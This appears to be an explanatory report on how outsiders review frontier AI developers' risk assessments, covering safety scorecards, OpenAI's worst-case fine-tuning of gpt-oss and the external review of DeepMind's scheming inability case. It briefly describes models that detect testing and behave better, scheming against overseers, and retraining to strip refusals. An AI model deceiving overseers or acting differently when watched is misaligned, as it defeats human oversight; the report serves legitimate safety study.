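# External evaluation of AI developers' internal risk assessment

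## What is reviewed, what is tested, and who does it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also assess how dangerous those models are. They choose which harms to look for, run most of the tests, judge their own safeguards and decide whether to release. In external evaluation, people outside the company check some part of this work. Some experiment on the models, while others read the company's evidence and reasoning and judge whether the conclusion follows.

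The usual argument for external evaluation starts from the weaknesses of self-assessment. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) names confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, which can undermine a developer's safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system stays within an acceptable bound. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add that a developer may fail to foresee what its product will do after release, and that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early so a launch can go ahead.

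### One risk, from threat to release

In its internal risk assessment, a developer identifies dangers, gathers evidence on them, judges their size and decides what to do. Several developers set these steps out in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they assess, at what thresholds they act, and how. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, reduces the typical framework to two stages, which are finding out whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards are good enough. The full process is more involved, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows in its treatment of one risk, that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

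Anthropic begins by distinguishing two routes to harm. People with little training could use a model to make an existing weapon, or a well-funded team could use one to develop a new weapon. Outside specialists can point out routes the company has missed, and Anthropic lists consulting such experts among its voluntary commitments. A route missed at this stage is also missed in later stages, because nobody designs a test for a danger that has not been identified.

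Each route then has a threshold. A model crosses the lower one when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The higher one concerns weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses it when a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Neither threshold is defined by a test score, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed one. An outsider can therefore ask how anyone would recognise a crossing, and also whether the thresholds have changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for novel weapons among the changes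 since the previous report.

Evaluations then supply the evidence. In the Forum's example, experts work out which step in making a weapon is the bottleneck, and the developer writes questions about laboratory protocols to test whether the model can help someone get past it. Outsiders can examine the questions, rerun the developer's tests, or run their own. Anthropic names three organisations that have done additional testing of its models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

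If the model is over the threshold, or might be, the developer next considers its safeguards. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), controls on who may use the model without them, rewards for reporting ways to bypass them, and security against theft of the model. The developer must then judge how much risk remains. An outsider can test the safeguards by attacking them, or assess whether the evidence supports the company's confidence in them.

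All of this goes into a risk report, a document in which the developer argues, with evidence, how large a given risk from its systems is. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. In-house experts draft it, colleagues look for gaps, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. In the August 2026 report, the section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, rests on eight numbered claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company has considered the threats that matter. Some claims in such a report are key claims, meaning that the conclusion would change if one of them did not hold. A reviewer can examine the support for each key claim separately.

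External reviewers have the least influence over the final step, the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. A full external review is compulsory only when the report covers models that could automate AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Even then, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their review can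 easily arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic says it will try to bring the review forward. The Trust may also request a review at any time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report and thought that it should next time.

Executives can also act without waiting for the next report. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Developers also use models internally, often before releasing them and sometimes without ever doing so. This internal deployment needs its own decision, and Anthropic describes its procedure for making one in the August report.

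### Process review and direct testing

Outsiders do two kinds of work in these steps. In a process review, they examine how the developer reached its conclusions about risk, including its list of threats, test design, records, and inferences. In direct testing, they run experiments on the model or its safeguards to produce new evidence. The Frontier Model Forum instead classifies outside work by purpose, and counts both rerunning a developer's tests and reading its documents as "confirmation". Under the definitions used here, a rerun is direct testing because it produces a new result.

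A process review can show that a reassuring test result means little. For example, a model may do badly on a quiz about pathogens, but the quiz may test general microbiology rather than the practical skills a novice would need to make a weapon. Repeating the quiz would not reveal this flaw, because finding it requires asking what the quiz is meant to measure. The Forum lists reasoning errors that reviewers commonly encounter: treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, citing favourable results and omitting the others, and assuming the conclusion.

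Some failures lie outside the model, so testing the model won't reveal them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from a disclosure in the company's August 2026 report. An outsider could have learned a good deal about the filters by attacking them on the public product for a month without discovering the conversations that never passed through them. The article also drew on an unusual part of the report, a critique of the risk assessment that Anthropic had its own model, Claude, write. According to that critique, senior people had argued on both sides over whether to raise the stated level of risk. An experiment on the model could not have revealed that either. Anthropic published both facts itself, but whether outside reviewers would have found them depends on which records they had been allowed to see.

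Direct testing can reveal problems that document review misses. Documents describe what a developer meant to build, so a reviewer who has only the documents cannot see a bug in the scoring code, a result that flips when someone slightly rewords the question, or how well a safeguard withstands a determined attacker. Even the Forum, whose members write such documents, acknowledges that reviewers without hands-on access cannot match dedicated attackers at finding new weaknesses.

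But a test that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluator produces is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Evaluation awareness adds to the difficulty, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave better in the test than in use. One limitation Anthropic lists for its August argument is that this awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. So a reviewer has to judge how much the test results show, and that judgement depends on someone having done the tests properly.

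### Shlegeris's distinctions

People use "third-party risk assessment" for activities that have little in common. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to classify them in a post of 31 May 2026, *Notes on axes of variation in third-party risk assessment*. Three of his distinctions are useful for what follows.

Shlegeris separates producing facts from analysing evidence. UK AISI produces a fact when it measures whether a model can carry out a dangerous task. Redwood analysed evidence when it reviewed OpenAI's account of training that had involved its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer or action. This distinction is similar to the one between direct testing and process review, but he also concludes from it that the two jobs call for different skills and that it is not obvious any one organisation should do both.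 He finds it odd that writers so often treat them as one job, and gives *Frontier AI Auditing* as an example.

Brundage and colleagues combine review and testing because harm can arise from the way a model, the hardware and the company's management interact, and someone who examines only one part may draw the wrong conclusion about the whole. Shlegeris would presumably answer that an analyst can put the parts together without having measured any of them. He expects that in the period of greatest risk, outsiders will generate only a small share of the relevant facts and the company will report the rest. If he is right, it matters a good deal whether the analyst can tell when the company's reports are wrong, and that is perhaps the best argument for keeping some testers available.

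He also distinguishes between reviewing a developer's case and building one's own. The outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden goals while deceiving its overseers, were reviewers looking for faults in the developer's argument. METR built its own case in its *Frontier Risk Report* on several companies. A reviewer has a definite text to work on, which saves time, but the developer has already chosen the question. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is partly an attempt to specify what information developers should hand over for a review to be worthwhile.

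The third distinction is whether readers can see all the evidence behind a conclusion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores published policies, gave one company 0% on third-party validation of its risk models. It quoted the vague policy sentences behind the score, so readers who think the score is harsh can dispute it. METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In this case, Anthropic had given METR non-public material for the review, so readers have to take some of the basis for METR's judgement on trust.

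Shlegeris calls this second arrangement "evidence-laundering", though he says he doesn't mean it as an insult and will probably change the term. His test is whether the conclusion depended on facts that the report leaves out. An evaluator who reports only that things look fine, based on private facts, is laundering evidence, but stating a fact that readers cannot check does not count. The private facts can also belong to the evaluator, and his table of real projects classifies tests of dangerous capabilities as laundering for this reason. Evaluators may withhold test material because a developer could train its next model on it.

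### Who the evaluators are, and what they depend on

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people were working full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI in January 2026. Most have only the access any customer has. The few who get more access usually have a few weeks with a model, and often only days.

Nonprofits do much of the best-known work. METR, which has 21 to 50 staff by the same estimate, focuses on what models can do autonomously, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. Philanthropy and payments from developers fund such organisations in varying proportions. They need the developer's consent to examine anything that isn't public, and they will need it again for the next model, which gives them a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks them to. Redwood is less exposed to this pressure. Shlegeris wrote that losing its official relationships with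 developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence.

Government institutes are publicly funded, so their budgets do not depend on pleasing developers. Their access mostly does, however, because developers take part voluntarily. UK AISI is the largest institute, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It and CAISI have had some of the deepest pre-release access of any outsiders. The institutes' priorities can change with the government.

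Academics generally work with public versions of models and published documents, funded by university salaries and research grants. They can usually publish what they like, but they see less of the internal process than other evaluators do. Developers sometimes bring them in. Google DeepMind paid the groups that tested its Gemini 1.5 Pro model in 2024, and some of these groups were academic.

Commercial auditors are the kind of evaluator most familiar from other industries. Companies already pay them to check ordinary computer security against established standards, and specialist firms such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well AI safeguards work. The client both grants the auditor access and pays its fees. Brundage and colleagues describe how this arrangement compromised Arthur Andersen, which was receiving about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting from the energy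 company Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal. They discuss having insurers, regulators or an industry levy fund audits instead, but find too little evidence to recommend any one of these.

Anthropic has written independence rules for reviewers of its risk reports. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the review may have a financial interest in the company, and those people may not have close personal ties to anyone there. Reviewers may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The company also intends to avoid teams that rely "entirely" on continued work with AI developers for their income and standing, though a small nonprofit with one or two other funders could easily meet this condition. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval.

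### Before 2025

Outside involvement began with occasional tests of finished or nearly finished models. In the first half of 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release. Developers also hired specialists for red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, but often only a handful of experts took part, for around ten hours each.

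In 2024 critics complained that outside evaluators rarely got even this much access before release. METR appeared from public information to have had no special access since its first two tests. The critics could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release, when Google DeepMind shared one with UK AISI, and they were unimpressed by it. The outside groups testing Gemini 1.5 Pro had several weeks with an early version and could turn its safety filters down or off, but they could see only the model's inputs and outputs. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

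External evaluations rarely examined the developer's own reasoning about risk. That began to change in October 2025, when Anthropic (2025) finished a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 and published it with METR's review, as a trial of how outsiders might hold the company to account. This was an exception at the time. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) still described outside evaluators as having mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, though by then the heads of some leading companies had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies.

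## Scoring safety policies from published documents

Several outside groups have graded developers' safety frameworks, which they can read without the developers' permission. In an early attempt, a team of 15 at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence rapidly reviewed company policies and gave Amazon 58%. The most detailed study is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the nonprofit SaferAI published in December 2025 and has since revised. It gives Amazon 18%. The two teams used different criteria, and probably different documents, so the lower score is not evidence that Amazon became less careful.

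### SaferAI's criteria

SaferAI's researchers scored twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They took their criteria from a scheme that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2025, so SaferAI is judging the companies by its own standard. The scheme's ideas are much older and come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. Under the scheme, a company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then chooses measurable signs that the risk is growing and sets in advance how strong its safeguards must be for each sign. If a model reaches the danger threshold and the safeguards fall short, the company stops until they are good enough.

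The study scores 65 criteria in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification covers finding dangers, and risk analysis and evaluation covers the acceptable level of risk and the thresholds. Risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks the decision-makers. The researchers set the weights within each group by their own judgement of what matters most.

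Each criterion gets one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework never mentions the subject, 25% if it addresses the subject partly and with little detail, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something earns more than a statement that it "may".

### One criterion, from policy text to score

Criterion 1.1.2 is about the dangers a framework leaves out. The researchers start from a list they consider standard for chatbots: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and loss of control, including AI that does AI research by itself. A company can satisfy the criterion by covering the whole list and dividing loss of control into more specific dangers. Otherwise it has to justify each omission with published research, threat modelling it discloses, or validation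 by named outside experts. It earns further credit for stating what would make it add a category later.

Cohere, one of the smaller developers, leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of models acting or replicating on their own. Its stated reason is that studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". In the passage the researchers quote, Cohere names no study, shows no threat modelling of its own and cites no outside expert. It got 10%, the score for a subject that a company has barely acknowledged. That seems a little harsh, since Cohere at least gave a reason.

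OpenAI got 50%, the highest score on this criterion. Its framework lists the conditions a risk must meet before the company tracks it, such as being plausible, measurable and severe, but does not explain why the excluded risks fail to meet those conditions. The study's main text describes OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks in the same sentence and the same terms, yet Meta got 10%. The researchers explain all 780 of the study's scores, including these two, in an appendix.

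The criterion makes up half of the score for known risks. Known risks make up 40% of the score for risk identification, which is a quarter of the overall score, so the criterion accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5% of a company's overall score. OpenAI scored 50% on this criterion and 75% for covering the list, an average of 63% for known risks. It scored 0% for finding unknown risks (weight 20%) and 18% for modelling how risks lead to harm (weight 40%). Its score for risk identification is therefore 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18, or about 32%.

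Some companies' total scores differ only slightly. Google DeepMind also got 10% on this criterion, and its total is about one point below Meta's. If the researchers had given it 25%, its total would have risen by three quarters of a point.

### Results and weakest areas

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, not the 2026 version. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

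The companies did worst at looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Nine of the twelve scored 0% on this and none scored more than 10%, although an earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a workstream for it. The companies also rarely say how much risk they would accept. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not state what probability of such harm would be too high. The median score was 6% for measures that would show a model is safe from loss of control.

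If one company adopted the best provision among the twelve on each criterion, it would score 54%. It would score 75% on governance, where the median is 20%, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The researchers suggest that the companies could copy good governance from one another or from older industries, while the methods for setting AI risk thresholds may not exist yet. If so, it is easier to fault a company for a low governance score than for a low score on risk analysis and evaluation.

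### Adding a questionnaire

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on more than their frameworks. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, including risk assessment, harms that have already occurred, and governance. Some indicators have little to do with how well a company assesses risk, such as whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

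The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects the evidence, and a panel of seven outside experts grades it. Each expert grades the domains that fit their field and decides how to weight the indicators. The Institute averages the grades within each domain and then across domains. For the domain on safety frameworks, it uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, but its own panel assigns the grades.

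To fill gaps in the public record, the Institute also sent the companies 35 questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier editions. In the previous edition, five of the eight companies answered, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

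AI developers' answers to the Future of Life Institute contain facts that a safety framework usually omits. In a 2025 round that the Institute published, OpenAI said some outside testers had used a version of its model without safety training or filters, and no tester had had continuous access for more than three weeks. It also said it had the final say on which of the testers' findings went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. xAI said it had commissioned no independent testing before release. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Institute cannot check such answers and has to assume they are true.

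Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grade boundaries are close enough together that the Index reports OpenAI's average of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

### Does a good document predict good practice?

Neither scorecard can establish whether companies do what they promise, and SaferAI's researchers leave that question to future work. Their criteria check that a process exists on paper. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still score well for having defined it. It could also score well for promising an audit, then hire a weak auditor.

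The best-documented mismatch between a developer's policy and its conduct is at xAI. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds and a promise to share evaluation results. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting those results. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. The draft was a poor guide to what xAI would do, but outsiders could spot the failure because xAI had put its promise in writing.

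A company's safety practices can also be better than its published policy. Campos told TIME that Google had scored comparatively low in SaferAI's ratings despite some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that such ratings did not account for all the company's safety work. Both can be right, since SaferAI now scores only the commitments in a framework.

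On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five that the researchers count as the frontier developers scored highest. The researchers note that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company whose models are far from dangerous can promise to halt at a threshold it does not expect to reach.

### How far graders agree

Readers can't easily tell how far graders agree, because neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute publishes the data. At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The Future of Life Institute publishes an average but keeps its experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot know whether a C means seven Cs or a mixture of Bs and Ds.

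Comparing scorecards is a rough substitute. A third scorecard, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch (2025), gives percentages for seven categories. Risk assessment has the largest weight, at 27%, followed by preventing models from scheming, at 21%.

| Company | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026, frameworks only | Future of Life Institute, July 2026, overall |
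|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 27% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 17% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | 5% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | 3% | D | F |

All three put Anthropic first and xAI last among these five. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, mostly because they measure different things. SaferAI gave Meta credit for describing in detail how its models might cause a catastrophe, and marked Google down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch scores what the companies have done. It gave Google 29% for risk assessment and Meta 1%, which accounts for nearly half of the 16-point gap between their overall scores. The Institute's framework scores are the most comparable to SaferAI's. Google is slightly ahead of Meta in them, though the Institute's experts graded some newer documents.

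Comparing companies from different countries is harder. In its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the Future of Life Institute warned that it was grading Chinese companies on self-governance and disclosure, which matter less in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. For the 2026 edition, it gave the experts summaries of Chinese law and let them decide how much allowance to make, so two experts reading the same summary could make quite different allowances.

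Shlegeris thinks rankings make sense when the aim is to pressure companies to behave better. But when an evaluator depends on confidential information, the prospect of a ranking gives companies a reason to withhold it. Scorers who use public documents mostly avoid this problem, though a company can still decline to answer a questionnaire.

### How to score silence

When a company has disclosed nothing about a practice, the scorer can treat the silence as failure or make a best guess, and Shlegeris sees a problem with each. Treating silence as failure gives companies a reason to disclose, but the score is no longer a fair estimate of how well they are doing. A company can then tell its employees, who know more than the scorer, that the scorer has no idea what is going on. A best guess is better calibrated, but it rewards silence from any company whose practice is worse than people assume.

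AI Lab Watch ran into the first problem when it initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Shlegeris recounts that some people at Google DeepMind said this made the scorecard less credible or usable. Their complaint was fair if readers took the rating as an estimate of how easily someone could steal Google's models.

A post called *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* gives examples of best guesses. Google DeepMind had claimed to meet SL2, the second level on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting models against theft. The post calls this claim "totally credible", although the company did not justify it. The post's guess is that OpenAI, which had disclosed nothing substantive, was slightly above SL2, and it calls xAI's claim about its own security "very implausible". Guesses like these probably depend heavily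 on reputation, which favours established companies. The post also considers SL2 inadequate for the models of the time, so a calibrated score for Google DeepMind might still have been low.

Scoring silence as zero is reasonable when the score measures disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google 0 for details of how it pays for licensed data, because Google declined to disclose them. Under the same rule, a company earns the point if it says a contract forbids disclosure. SaferAI's zeros are also easy to defend, because it scores public commitments. A zero misleads when the category is called something like "security" and readers take the score as a finding about the company's defences.

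The Future of Life Institute does not score some practices that companies rarely disclose, such as their spending on protecting models from theft, but it still asks its experts to grade companies on very little evidence. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three companies got an F. Answering the institute's questionnaire is one of the 37 indicators, so a company that ignores it loses credit on that indicator and also leaves gaps in the evidence for others.

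Scorers could publish a score for disclosure and a separate best estimate of the company's actual practice, with a range around it. A company that disclosed little would still get a low disclosure score, and its employees would have less reason to dismiss the scorecard.

### Where an evaluator should look next

An evaluator about to examine Google DeepMind learns little from its total score of 20%. Scores on individual criteria are more useful, as long as the evaluator treats a low score as something to ask the company about. Every company scored close to zero on finding dangers its policy doesn't list, so an evaluator could ask which threats the staff considered and dropped. No company scored more than 10% for stating in numbers how well its safeguards against misuse must work. This makes a company's claim that its safeguards are sufficient hard to assess from the document, and direct testing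 would add more.

G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits, and a compliance review could check whether those audits took place. All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they commit not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, so an evaluator would be wise to agree on the right to publish before starting work.

Changes between versions of a policy may be the most useful thing for an evaluator to follow up. Google DeepMind's framework once gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, and named the internal councils that would review risks. The next version dropped the figure and replaced the councils' names with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI lowered the company's scores but could not tell whether its practice had changed. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute's experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and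 Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic published a long explanation of its change. If a company has not explained a change, an evaluator with inside access could ask who proposed the new wording and what the company would now do differently.

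## Reviewing the method of a single safety experiment

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. Once such a model is out, its developer can't recall it or add safeguards. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate before the release how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. It asked outsiders to criticise the design of this experiment rather than repeat it. They had much more information than someone scoring a published policy does, but only about one piece of work.

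### The worst case OpenAI tried to estimate

A released model refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it as released reveals little about what someone could do with it after retraining. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team, acting as an attacker, retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

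The team asked whether such an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also asked whether releasing the model would substantially advance what open models could already do.

OpenAI's answer to both questions was no. In biology, the retrained model beat o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. In cybersecurity, it never did better than o3. But these results show only what one team achieved, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and that better tools or more extensive retraining might have raised the scores. A reviewer could therefore help by pointing out where the team had not tried hard enough.

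### What the reviewers received

The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and had one hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) also lists transcripts of test runs. These transcripts, and the preliminary results in the draft, came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the team had tried the method first. The Frontier Model Forum considers early reviews the most valuable because the developer can still change the design. The drawback in this case was that the reviewers made their recommendations before OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments, so they could not take those results into account.

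OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to propose an additional test or a way of drawing out dangerous capabilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the result for others to use.

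### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model reads a laboratory procedure containing an error, learns what went wrong in the experiment, and has to suggest a fix. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so whether OpenAI classed a model as High might depend largely on ProtocolQA. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was robust, and to retrain gpt-oss on material more like the test's.

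An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training examples in which the model had to find errors planted in laboratory procedures, and built a second test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. The retrained gpt-oss still fell short of the experts on both tests. This is better evidence than the original design could have given, because OpenAI had now trained the model specifically in its weakest skill.

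Other changes made the results easier to interpret. OpenAI separated refusals from failures, since a refusal scores zero just as a wrong answer does. It explained its assumptions about attackers with few resources. It also plotted how scores rose with repeated attempts, and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking challenges. Reviewers had also asked for clearer expert baselines, but the one for ProtocolQA is still confusing. In the model card, OpenAI calls the 54% baseline the experts' "consensus" score, while Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th percentile of expert accuracy.

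OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. It gave reasons for declining the other three:

- One proposal was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected little gain from full reruns.
- Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release.
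- The last was a comparison of how refusals affect the scores of open and closed models. OpenAI's closed models already answered nearly all the harmless stand-in tasks, so it expected to learn little.

These are reasonable answers, though the first is a prediction that OpenAI could have tested.

OpenAI only partly followed the most important recommendation. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR could judge whether the tests were sound, but not how much better gpt-oss would have had to do for OpenAI to reach the opposite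 conclusion. This recommendation probably explains why METR counts eight of its 17 recommendations as implemented and OpenAI counts nine.

### Why OpenAI chose a review, and what went unchecked

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides outside assessments into three kinds. In independent evaluations, outside teams apply their own methods to an early version of a model. For GPT-5, they tested skills such as long autonomous work and cyberattacks, and some could read the model's chain of thought. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Biologists, for example, worked through their own scenarios with a version of GPT-5 that does not refuse, and scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Both of these kinds are direct testing. The third, methodology review, is a form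 of process review.

OpenAI chose a methodology review for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such an experiment. This is a good reason, because an outsider with a smaller budget would probably have mounted a weaker attack, and its failure would have shown little. Repeating the experiment is also hazardous, since a successful attempt creates another model trained to be dangerous that somebody has to keep secure. OpenAI did not release its own retrained versions. Outsiders have been able to retrain gpt-oss themselves since its release in August 2025, but OpenAI cannot undo that release, whatever they find.

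Like any review of documents, this one could miss errors in how OpenAI ran the tests. METR reports receiving a detailed description of the training data, but not the data itself. It does not list any gpt-oss transcripts among the materials it received, and it relied on what OpenAI published for the final scores. In the case of the ProtocolQA flaw, for example, METR could recommend a check, but OpenAI had to carry out the corrected runs. Readers also cannot see everything that changed between the draft and the published paper, because OpenAI had METR remove a comparison of the two as confidential.

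One reviewer, SecureBio, also tested the retrained gpt-oss directly. On average across four automated biology tests, the model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. According to OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual testing, gpt-oss was below o3 in reliability and depth. The outside evidence therefore supports OpenAI's first conclusion, but by a smaller margin than OpenAI's own tests suggest.

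The second conclusion requires more trust in OpenAI, which itself compared gpt-oss with Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, two open models released after SecureBio had finished. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open models' dangerous biological capabilities. The comparison was cautious in one respect. The team hadn't retrained the rival models for harm, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could be and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Wallace and colleagues also point out that such comparisons are limited, because a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

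### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Outsiders can also review a single safety argument with much less help from the developer. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, so a model lacking either would be safe in this respect. Their tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

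*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assesses whether the safety case is strong enough to justify deploying the model. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, working from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on their draft near the end.

The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps, beginning with the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, though nobody had hidden either fault. Both incidents were accidents, but a hostile change might pass through the same weak controls. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers'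 own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

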